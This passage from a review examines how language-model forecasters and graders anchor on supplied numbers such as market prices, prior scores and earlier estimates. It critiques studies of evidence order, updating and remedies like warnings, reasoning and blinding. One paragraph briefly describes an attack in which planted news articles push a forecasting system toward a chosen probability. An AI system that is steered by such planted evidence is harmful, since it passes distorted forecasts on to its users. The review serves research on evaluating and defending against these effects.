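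Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were given, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The first claim is somewhat too strong, because the test compares forecasters with the price on the day the forecast was due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw.

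A forecast's similarity to the market price is weak evidence that the model copied the price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. But about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters would mostly agree. Forecasters and traders may also use the same news. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

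Betting against the market is another check, since a forecaster with information that the price lacks should be able to profit from it. Yang and colleagues simulated a $1 bet on each market, on whichever side the model considered underpriced. The best model got back an average of 98 cents per dollar. However, returns varied widely, and a model can improve on some prices without making money overall.

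Paired runs, with and without the market price, allow a more direct measurement. If a model forecasts 50% without the price and 60% when shown a price of 70%, its weight on the price is (60 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 0.5. A researcher would need to average repeated runs, because a model's forecasts vary by chance, and leave out questions where the unaided forecast is close to the price. If the average weight were higher than the weight that best predicts the outcomes, the model would be following the price too closely. ForecastBench's paired runs could support this analysis, but Dominus used them only to compare accuracy.

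### Showing a model the crowd forecast or averaging the two

A user with a crowd forecast can show it to the model or combine it with the model's own forecast afterward. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues tested both options on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Seeing the median human forecast improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%. Averaging that median with the model's own forecast improved accuracy more.

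By the formula above, the Brier score of a simple average of two forecasts is never worse than the midpoint of their separate scores, and it improves on that midpoint more when the forecasts differ more. Showing a model the crowd forecast offers no such guarantee, because the model might move toward the crowd on questions where its own forecast was better.

More recent results depend on the system and the prompt. Alur and colleagues' system beat the market price when it had both the price and a good search tool. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi "mention markets", in which traders bet on whether a company will use a particular word in its next earnings call. The markets covered 70 calls. The model got the transcript of the company's previous call, up to 100 news items and, in some versions, the market price from a week before the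 call.

One version included the price as plain text, and another told the model to treat the price as a baseline and revise it using the other evidence. The table also shows the calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without the price | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.1 with the price as plain text | 0.167 | 0.071 |
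| GPT-5.1 with the price as a baseline to revise | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| 70% market price, 30% baseline version | 0.139 | 0.067 |

The instruction to start from the price clearly helped, giving the best calibration of any forecast in the table, though the market still had a better Brier score. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be poor at separating likely events from unlikely ones, which worsens its Brier score.

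Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to having the model reason about the price and revise it. A simpler explanation is that the instruction kept the model closer to the price, which was more accurate than its own estimate. In that case, the forecasts improved because the model anchored more strongly. Comparing how far the forecasts were from the price in the two versions would help test this.

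In the baseline version, the model's forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 12 percentage points, judging by the scores, so the model was not simply copying the price. Its forecasts scored slightly worse than the price, but combining the two scored 0.001 better than the price alone, which suggests the forecasts contained some useful information. That gain may be due to chance, because it is small and markets on the same call are not independent.

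Kim and colleagues also suggest that the model is most useful when the market is uncertain. In 70 markets, the baseline version and the price were on opposite sides of 50%. The model was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 markets priced between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32. The first result is only slightly better than a coin toss, so the data show more clearly that the model was usually wrong when it contradicted the market outside that range.

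The 2024 finding about averaging probably applies here too. Kim and colleagues don't report a simple average of the price and the forecast the model made without seeing it, but under the formula that average's Brier score could be no higher than 0.170. The average would have beaten the plain-text version if the two forecasts typically differed by about 10 points or more, which is likely given how much less accurate the model was. Adding a price to a prompt without instructions may therefore be a poor way to use it.

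### Forecasts with a false number

All of these experiments used real prices, mostly from popular or heavily traded markets. They show that models benefit from good prices, but they don't test whether models can recognize a bad one. That would require putting an arbitrary or false number in the prompt.

Nguyen's 2024 finance study, *Human bias in AI models?*, found that mentioning a high or low value beforehand significantly shifted the forecasts of all four models tested (GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5). These models are now several generations old. Current models resist anchors better on factual questions, but that resistance may not carry over to forecasts, which have no stored answer to recall.

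None of the newer forecasting studies described here inserted a false price. *The Corroboration Illusion* comes closest. It considers an attacker who tries to move a forecasting system's probability toward "yes" or "no" by planting news articles for it to find. The articles may not mention the forecasting question or its market, so they supply false evidence about the event rather than a false probability.

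In a market with few traders, one person may be able to move the price cheaply, and an AI forecaster that followed that price would pass the distortion on to its users. A price that predates important news could also distort the forecast.

A researcher could test directly for anchoring on market prices by giving a model the same news in separate calls but stating different prices. If a contract's real price is 70%, the stated prices could be 50% and 90%. Forecasts of 55% and 75% would then give an anchoring index of 0.5, which is the 20-point difference between the forecasts divided by the 40-point difference between the stated prices. The researcher could repeat the test, describing the market as having either thousands of trades or only three. A model that weighs evidence sensibly should have a much lower index for the market with three trades. The researcher would also have to block prediction-market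 sites, as Alur and colleagues did, so that the model couldn't find the real price.

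## Do AI forecasters update enough, and does the order of evidence matter?

AI forecasters often revise their probabilities poorly, sometimes changing them too little and sometimes overreacting to the latest headlines. There is little direct evidence that they anchor on their own earlier forecasts. The order of evidence matters, most clearly for agents that search for documents themselves. Some models give more weight to what comes first, others to what comes last.

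### Comparing a model's revisions with the crowd's

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) introduced EvolveCast in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* It is a benchmark of 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question from Metaculus with a news article. Each question had forecasts from at least 100 people. To find the articles, the researchers treated every new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the preceding week, and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment.

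For each pair, the models rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10 twice, once given the question and the date it was posted, and once given the question and the news item's date, title and headline. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in each model's rating with the change in the crowd's forecast between the same dates. They used the crowd as the benchmark instead of the final outcome because a good forecaster shouldn't jump to 100% on weak evidence, even if the event later happens.

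The six models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were general models, and three were reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the reasoning models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or no change).

| Reasoning model | Latest news item | All news items so far | Latest news item and the crowd's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 25.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |
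| Qwen-7B | 35.3% | 32.4% | 30.8% |
| Llama-8B | 33.6% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

The general models scored 22% to 26% with the latest item. Yuan and colleagues write that models often get the direction right, but these scores are below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. The scale is part of the problem, because a crowd that goes from 60% to 61% counts as moving up, while a model on a ten-point scale must move a whole point or stay where it is. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, Qwen-7B scored 46.8% and Llama-8B 49.2%.

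Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models' revisions were too small, but their measure can't establish this. It squares the difference between the model's change and the crowd's, so if the crowd rises by 5 points, a model that doesn't move and a model that rises by 10 get the same error. They also convert the crowd's forecasts to a scale on which 50% stays at 0.50 but 90% becomes 0.70, so a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 20 points instead of 40.

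The crowd also had more information. The change in its forecast covers the time from the day the question was posted to the day of the news item, which may include months of events, while the model saw a single headline. Giving the models all the news items up to that day didn't help. The two larger models became more likely to change their forecasts when the crowd's hadn't changed, which looks more like a reaction to noise than a reluctance to update.

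For the last column of the table, the prompt also included the crowd's forecast for that date. A model that copied this number would have followed the crowd's larger moves, but agreement with the crowd fell in the two larger models in the table. Stronger models make good use of market prices, so this failure may be specific to small models.

In EvolveCast, the second prompt never contained the model's first answer, so weak revision there isn't evidence that models anchor on their own forecasts. A model could revise its forecast too little because it misread the headline, and the forecast could also change through random sampling alone.

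### Overreacting to the news

News can also move forecasts too far. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions, with and without up to ten news snippets. In one example, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on June 13, but changed its answer after reading about record highs. In another, a model changed its correct "no" to "yes" after reading headlines about a likely rise in US tariffs on China.

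On average, news raised GPT-5's accuracy from 62.7% to 66.0% and lowered the other three models' accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each difference amounts to three to six questions, so the examples show that overreaction happens but not how common it is.

The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news. If it had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, its Brier score could not have exceeded 0.34, but the published figure is 0.40. Some of its confidence ratings for "no" may have been counted as probabilities of "yes".

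### When a model can see its own earlier estimate

Karkar and Chopra's prompt told the model to write an initial probability, consider whether it was too confident, and then give a final answer. The initial number was therefore in the context, but their accuracy figures and Brier scores cover only the final answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied how a model's stated belief changes as it reasons. GPT-4o read the reasoning step by step and rated how likely the text made the event seem. The researchers then fit a line across many questions:

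change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

A rational forecaster should have an M of 0, because anyone who expects to raise their forecast later should raise it now. A positive M means that beliefs drift further in the direction they already leaned.

On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per reasoning step and was significantly positive in 15 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. But a third of the prompts told the model to stick to its initial view. M averaged 0.018 when the prompt asked for critical thinking and 0.031 when it gave neither instruction. At 0.031, a gap between forecasts of 30% and 70% would grow from 40 to 41.2 points in one step, and to about 54 points after ten steps if the drift continued at that rate. When two copies of a model debated the question instead, none of the 18 scores was significant.

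This drift differs from anchoring, because a forecaster that never moved from its first number would have an M of 0. A positive M means that beliefs keep moving without new outside evidence. Some of the drift may be harmless, because the opening lines of an argument may express only part of the model's view. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, are old.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether an early guess changes a later answer. Agents searched for answers to questions about fictional people and events, and in one condition they had to state a hypothesis before searching. This made no detectable difference in eight of the nine models and raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in the ninth, GLM-5. But the agents had no real basis for guessing about invented people, so they may have given up their guesses more easily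 than they would a considered forecast.

A wrong guess from the user was more harmful, reducing accuracy in six of the nine models. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Its searches found a document contradicting the guess in 76% of runs without the guess and 21% of runs with it. An early estimate can therefore affect a forecast by changing what the agent searches for, even if the agent doesn't anchor on the number itself.

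In a separate test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten fruitless search steps. Most models were then less likely to change strategy than they were after a neutral record of the same length. Describing the work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. The content of a model's context may matter more than whether the model wrote it.

### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

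Some systems deliberately carry an earlier estimate forward. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which maintains a written "belief state". This contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. The system works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and, if it comes from a prediction market or forecasting site, the current price or crowd forecast.
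2. It writes a belief state and chooses an action, such as searching the web or fetching a series of data.
3. The software carries out the action and filters out information from after the forecast date.
4. The model reads the result along with everything so far, revises the belief state, explains the change and chooses another action.
5. The cycle repeats until the model submits a forecast or reaches the limit of ten steps.
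6. The system averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

Despite the name, the system doesn't apply Bayes' theorem. The model simply writes a new probability.

Murphy removed the belief state but kept the searches and the full history. The table uses the Brier Index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Score without belief state | Change with belief state (95% interval) | Change on market questions only |
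|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | +5.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | +4.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) | −0.62 |

The belief state helped both Gemini models, mainly on market questions, but not GPT-5.4. Murphy suggests that the belief state may make forecasts more stable or lead to better searches. On market questions, the standard deviation of forecasts across separate runs did fall for the Gemini models, from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Flash, but it rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

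Useful anchoring could produce the same pattern. If the model copies the market price into its first belief state and revises from there, its forecasts will stay closer to the price and to each other. Gemini Pro scored 84.2 on market questions with the belief state and 78.9 without it, which is worse than the 81.5 it would have scored by repeating the price.

### Could the carried-forward probability be an anchor?

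In one of Murphy's examples, a model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast went from 50% to 5% and then to 65%, where it stayed for seven steps. It fell to 28% only when the model submitted its answer. The name did not appear in time.

Murphy attributes the final drop to concerns the model already had, which would mean the forecast had lagged behind the evidence. But the last search before the drop found that the site used static map images, so the model may just have been responding to that. The earlier jump from 5% to 65% also shows that the carried-over number didn't always anchor the forecast.

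Models can give a summary of earlier evidence too much or too little weight when new evidence arrives. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as counts of heads and tails. They then added 16 tosses and used the change in the models' estimates to calculate how many tosses the earlier belief was worth. The correct value is 64 in both cases. Beliefs based on the full sequence were worth 20 to 53 tosses, and those based on the counts were worth 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question.

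Suppose a coin lands heads in 75% of its first 64 tosses, but only 25% of the next 16. A forecaster who weights every toss equally will estimate the chance of heads at about 65%. One who gives the first 64 tosses the weight of only 9 will estimate 43%, and one who gives them the weight of 151 will estimate 70%.

The weight the models gave to a reported probability was even less predictable. Li and colleagues told six of the models what chance of heads a source had reported and how often the source's earlier reports had been accurate. One model didn't revise the reported figure at all after 16 tosses. The other five gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. Changing the question made all six revise it more readily.

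Reasoning largely solved the problem in the coin task. Three models that wrote down the counts before answering gave the earlier tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether those tosses were presented as a sequence or as counts. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave them a weight close to 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the sequence. News reports are harder to count than coin tosses, so reasoning may not help as much with a written summary of news.

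Murphy also tried hiding the old probability from the model. The model sees the evidence summary with the probability removed, and rates each search result from 0 to 10 on how typical it would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if the event were not. A formula then turns the two ratings into a change in the log-odds. With the damping factor that worked best, ratings of 8 and 4 would raise a forecast from 50% to 56%.

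On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the ordinary system. Hiding the old number therefore didn't improve forecasts overall, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether seeing that number makes forecasts worse.

A better test would change only the probability in a saved belief state, for example from 40% to 60%, then let the forecaster continue and compute the anchoring index from the final forecasts. If the model still had all the original evidence, the number would add no information and the index should be close to 0. If it had only the summary, some reliance on the number would be sensible. None of the studies described here ran this test or otherwise varied a forecaster's own earlier probability.

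### Early and late evidence

A forecaster should reach the same probability whatever order the evidence comes in, unless the order itself is informative. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes departures from this rule with a single number, a. In simplified form:

new log-odds = (1 + a) × old log-odds + strength of new evidence

If a is 0, order makes no difference. If a is positive, early evidence gets more weight, and if a is between −1 and 0, late evidence gets more weight. Suppose a is −0.2, the forecast starts at 50%, and there are two reports, one of strength +2 and one of strength −1. If the positive report comes first, the final log-odds are 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, or 65%. If it comes last, they are 0.8 × (−1) + 2 = 1.2, or 77%. If a were 0, the forecast would be 73% in either order.

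Every model tested on the paper's arithmetic task had a negative a. But *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that early evidence had more influence. It placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items and filled the other places with neutral text. In four model configurations, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first. The effect was largest in a classifier that also had the study's best Brier score, so a forecaster can be sensitive to order and still be relatively accurate.

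Whether early or late evidence has more influence may depend on the task. A model that does arithmetic on a running total might lose track of early terms, while one that reads a list of findings might interpret later items in light of the first. Neither study tested these explanations.

Order can matter even when every item is informative. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated an unknown function from a few measurements and could reach different results when the same measurements came in a different order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, always reached the same result regardless of order.

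### Which document a search agent sees first

When an agent does its own searching, order can affect what it reads as well as how it weighs the evidence. Xiao and Yu tested this with 200 fictional scenarios. In one, the question is who directed an invented symposium in 2003. Three documents support the correct name, two support a wrong one, and the rest are neutral.

The agent's first search returned three short extracts, one each from a correct, a wrong and a neutral document. The researchers swapped the positions of only the correct and wrong documents. In a separate condition, the agent couldn't search but received the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt. The table shows how much more often each model adopted the wrong answer when a wrong document came first.

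| Model | Shift when searching (points) | Shift with all evidence supplied (points) | No answer chosen when searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
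| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

The shifts were statistically significant for all nine models in the search condition, but only for Qwen3-Next when all the evidence was supplied. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, also showed no detectable effect when all the evidence was supplied, but it returned too many empty responses in the search condition to give a clear result there.

This comparison doesn't show that searching itself causes the order effect, because the agents that searched also saw less evidence. They had only three tool calls, so after one search they could open at most two documents, often one on each side. The agents that received everything saw three documents supporting the correct answer and two supporting the wrong one. Order has more influence when the evidence is nearly balanced, as it does in close comparisons between two answers.

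The condition without searching also didn't isolate the effect of the first document, because Xiao and Yu reshuffled the remaining documents separately for each version. A shift of 0 can also occur because a model declined to choose an answer, rather than because it resisted the wrong document. GLM-5 declined in about two-thirds of these runs, and Xiao and Yu counted those runs as not adopting the wrong answer. A cleaner experiment would give both groups the same full documents in the same order, and vary only whether the agent had to open them itself.

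The agents also went wrong in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened a correct one in 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened a correct document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. Requiring agents to open more documents might therefore help Opus 5 more than Sol.

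The size of the effect also depends on the search tool. Opus 5's shift was 7 points in one earlier version of the setup and 36 in another. These versions had different rules for the first page and the number of calls. The questions had fixed answers and the documents were a sentence or two long, so these figures don't show how far a real forecast would move. Real search engines also try to put the most relevant pages first, so an agent has some reason to start at the top, though a relevant page can still be wrong.

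## Which measures reduce the pull of a supplied number?

Keeping an irrelevant number out of the prompt is the only measure that works reliably, because a model can't react to a number it never receives. Telling a model to ignore the number has mostly failed, though a warning helped in one classification task. Other remedies, such as reasoning and asking for several estimates, help some models and make others worse.

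A remedy works if adding it to both prompts, one with the supplied number and one without, brings the model's answers closer together. It can also reduce accuracy and use more tokens, which raises the price of a call.

### Withholding the number or asking the model to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant scores out of a judge's prompt. They did not test this as a remedy, but it hardly needs testing, because deleting an old score adds no expense and saves a few tokens.

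Withholding an informative number reduces accuracy. For example, GPT-5.1's forecasts of company earnings calls were clearly worse without the market price. In such cases, a user can get the model's answer first and then combine it with the number.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared withholding information with asking a model to ignore it. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a "blinded" version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the answers were from the blinded ones, measured as the average absolute difference in the log-odds of "yes".

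| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, with the original still in context | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their answers to the blinded prompts, which didn't give the person's race or gender. The redacted copy removed the significant differences between groups, but the answers for all groups still differed from the blinded ones. Some of the added distance may come from the instructions themselves, because the blinded prompts had none.

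These figures don't show how many decisions changed. A difference of 3.85 multiplies the odds by 47, which turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 98% but a 99% chance into only 99.98%.

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. The prompts they sent often revealed the person's gender through pronouns. The researchers therefore supplied correctly redacted prompts and showed each model the blinded copy's answer. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and their answers came closer to the blinded ones than under any instruction.

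A developer who can remove the information does not need to pass the blinded answer to a model that has seen everything, and doing so can bring some of the bias back. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% of the time when it did not. None of these tests involved a numerical anchor, but they suggest that using the blinded answer directly is safer.

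### Why a flat response can hide a shift

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to GPT-4.1's grading prompt. One required the model to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring, and the other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision labels. With each prompt, GPT-4.1 graded the same summary 100 times without a prior score and 100 times with each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

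| Prompt | Grade without prior score | Grade with prior score | Shift | Change per extra point in prior score | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 | 515 |
| Chain of thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 | 606 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 546 |

Neither the warning nor chain of thought reduced the shift. The warning raised the average grade with a prior score from 3.82 to 4.04, back above the pass mark of 4, but it raised the grades without a prior score by slightly more. Chain of thought also raised the grades without a prior score but hardly changed those with one, so the gap grew. The trial had no human grade to show which average was closest to what the summary deserved.

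The warning removed the effect of the number's size. Judging by the fitted slope, raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 would raise the new grade by about 0.8 points with the standard prompt, but would make almost no difference with the warning. The prior scores still affected the grade when the warning was used, each lowering it by nearly half a point.

The anchoring index would miss this shift because it compares only high and low anchors. The average shift can also miss an effect, because upward and downward shifts cancel out. If anchors of 4 and 10 move a grade of 7 to 6 and 8, the average shift is 0 but the index is 0.33. A test of a remedy therefore needs several anchors and a control without one.

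### Where warnings have helped

The warning worked better in the compliance system, where GPT-4.1 saw a wrong label from an earlier classifier. On the 219 samples that the earlier classifier had labeled correctly, a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with the standard prompt. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the label. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a modest loss is still possible.

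The warning did not remove the effect on the 222 samples that the earlier classifier had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them when it couldn't see the wrong label and 22.5% when it could. The next table combines both groups.

| Prompt | Correct without label (of 441) | Correct with wrong label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 215 | 175 | −40 |
| Chain of thought | 231 | 187 | −44 |
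| Warning | 229 | 213 | −16 |

The warning prevented more than half of the damage and used few extra tokens. Chain of thought made GPT-4.1 somewhat more accurate overall but no more resistant to the label.

*Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues) reports more success with warnings written for each prompt. The researchers added misleading remarks to yes-or-no questions, such as a user's opinion that the wrong answer was correct. They then had the reasoning model QwQ write a warning about the bias, which they placed after the remark. The warnings raised accuracy in all five models tested, and some models scored higher than they had on the original questions without the remarks.

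That last result is a reason for caution. If a model learns that a remark about a yes-or-no question is misleading, it can give the opposite answer. This doesn't work for numerical anchors, because ruling out 60 still leaves every other number possible.

Warnings were only partly effective in the price negotiations run by Takenami and colleagues. They scored each deal on a scale from 0, the highest price the buyer considered acceptable, to 1, the buyer's target price. When the seller opened high, the buyer's average score fell by 0.37 to 0.63, depending on the model. Warning the buyer about this tactic recovered about a sixth of the loss in GPT-4o, a quarter in GPT-4, 30% in Llama 3 and half in Qwen2.5.

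Asking a model to ignore an expert's prediction did even less to reduce anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tried four prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 12 questions from a prediction game. Each question came with a relevant fact and a low or high prediction attributed to an expert. The prompts asked the model to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the expert, or to reflect on its answer and correct it.

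With no remedy, GPT-4's answers after the high and low predictions differed by a median of 92% of the gap between the two predictions, and GPT-4o's by 95%. These medians are calculated from the published averages. With the four remedies, the medians were between 86% and 97%. With the instruction to ignore the expert, they were 91% and 97%. A model that obeyed this instruction would have had a gap of about 0, even though following an expert may otherwise be sensible. Lou and Sun note that Nguyen's 2024 finance study also found no consistent benefit from chain of thought or an instruction to ignore the earlier conversation, though Nguyen used only five questions.

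### Does reasoning help?

The clearest evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring comes from the same price negotiations, where Takenami and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ with Qwen2.5, the model it was built from. A high opening price lowered QwQ's score as a buyer by 0.26 and Qwen2.5's by 0.41. For an apartment with target prices of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer, these losses are about $190 and $290. When the researchers also told QwQ about the tactic, the loss disappeared.

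OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did not show the same benefit, with a loss of 0.40 compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o. It did better than GPT-4o only when the researchers told both models about the tactic (0.20 versus 0.32). The study's general conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring therefore rests mainly on the results for QwQ.

Huang and colleagues also favor reasoning, partly because reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring on SynAnchors. They tested reasoning more directly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a two-stage prompt that had the model set a standard for its thinking before it answered. The table shows how many questions met the researchers' criteria for anchoring. The totals vary because they excluded questions with too few usable answers.

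| Model and question type | Standard prompt | Two-stage prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparison with the anchor | 23 of 60 | 11 of 58 |
| Qwen, comparison with the anchor | 26 of 60 | 20 of 58 |
| Llama, slot machine | 11 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Qwen, slot machine | 14 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The prompt helped when the question asked the model to consider the anchor, but not when the number was plainly irrelevant. Part of the increase on the slot-machine questions may be an artifact, because longer reasoning can make answers more variable and that measure counts changes in either direction.

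Other prompts that asked for more thought did not help. Telling the models to think carefully raised the overall share of questions with anchoring from 35% to 37% in Llama and from 40% to 43% in Qwen. Giving them another turn to improve their answers raised it to 38% in Llama and 48% in Qwen. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* likewise found no benefit from longer reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's grades fell by 0.27 points when it saw a low prior score.

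These results may conflict because reasoning reduces anchoring only when it gives the model a better estimate of its own to rely on. Jhang provides some support, although the experiment tested wording rather than anchoring. Four models calculated an overall chance of success from two groups' success rates or the equivalent failure rates. The wording changed their answers by 9.2 percentage points on average when they answered directly, but this difference disappeared when they wrote out the arithmetic.

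The right grade for a summary can't be calculated, and a judge that reasons about the summary can just as easily look for faults that would justify the earlier score. This might explain why chain of thought made GPT-4.1's grade depend more on the earlier score, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

### Anchors on both sides

Lou and Sun also showed GPT-4 the low and high predictions together. In eight of the 12 questions, GPT-4's answer without either prediction lay between its answers with the low one alone and the high one alone. In those eight, its answer with both was very close to its original answer. For the temperature in Ottawa, it answered 68°F without the predictions and 68.5°F with both.

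On the other four questions, both predictions moved GPT-4's answer in the same direction, and showing them together did not help. On one question, GPT-4 answered 16 with neither prediction and 22 with both. Opposing anchors cancel only if they lie on opposite sides of the unanchored answer, and a user who already has that answer could use it directly.

The unanchored answers are also a poor guide to accuracy. The prompt for the Ottawa question included the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, so GPT-4 seems to have repeated that number when it had no anchor. Lou and Sun did not compare the answers with the actual outcomes, and on questions where both experts predicted a higher number, raising the answer may have been right.

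### Asking for several estimates

Jhang also tested asking the model for five estimates in one response, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average as its answer. The weights add up to 1. This method lowered the anchoring index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

The gap between the estimates after the high and low anchors shrank from about 115% to 32% in Qwen3-8B and grew from 3% to 17% in gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages over up to 50 questions, not planned tests. Jhang's planned test for Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant change.

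The format may make a model consider alternatives when it would otherwise copy the anchor. But a model that knows the answer must still fill the other four places, and it may use the anchor for one of them. Suppose the true value is 200 and the anchors are 300 and 133.3. If the model puts 80% of the weight on 200 and 20% on the anchor, its weighted answers are 220 and 186.7, and the index rises from 0 to 0.20. This matches the figure for gpt-oss-120b, though Jhang did not establish that this caused the rise.

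The format can also make answers less accurate. In a follow-up, Jhang gave four models, including Qwen3-8B, probability problems with known answers. Their average error was 0.8 percentage points when they wrote out the arithmetic for a single answer, 5.1 when they gave a single answer directly, 7.8 when asked for several estimates without weights and 10.5 when asked for several estimates with weights. Using the weights instead of a simple average of the same estimates changed the error by about 0.05 points, so asking for weights made the answers worse whether or not the final average used them.

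On the problems about success and failure rates, however, answering with several weighted estimates reduced the error from 7.9 to 2.1 points. So the format doesn't always make answers worse, and a developer would have to test it on the intended task.

Jhang also tried changing the answer scale. In a test with only four problems, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's answers after high and low anchors shrank from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points when the model gave several estimates from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. In a larger test with the four models from the follow-up, the 0-to-13 scale reduced the share of responses that repeated a number given in the problem from 31% to 1%, but raised the average error by 6.8 points.

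### Training against anchoring

Ordinary training to follow instructions does not remove anchoring. Owusu and colleagues measured how far slot-machine numbers shifted the expected answer, as a share of the range between the options. In Qwen2.5-7B, low and high anchors shifted it by 11% and 13% before this training and by 14% and 20% afterward. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of low anchors grew from 3.5% to 6.3%, and the effect of high anchors fell from 4.2% to 2.3%.

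Huang and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring in the same two instruction-tuned models by fine-tuning each on its own conversations without anchors. On the slot-machine questions, anchoring fell from 11 of 38 questions to 9 of 36 in Llama and from 14 of 40 to 11 of 40 in Qwen. Differences this small could easily be chance. The training changed nothing on the questions that asked for a comparison with the anchor.

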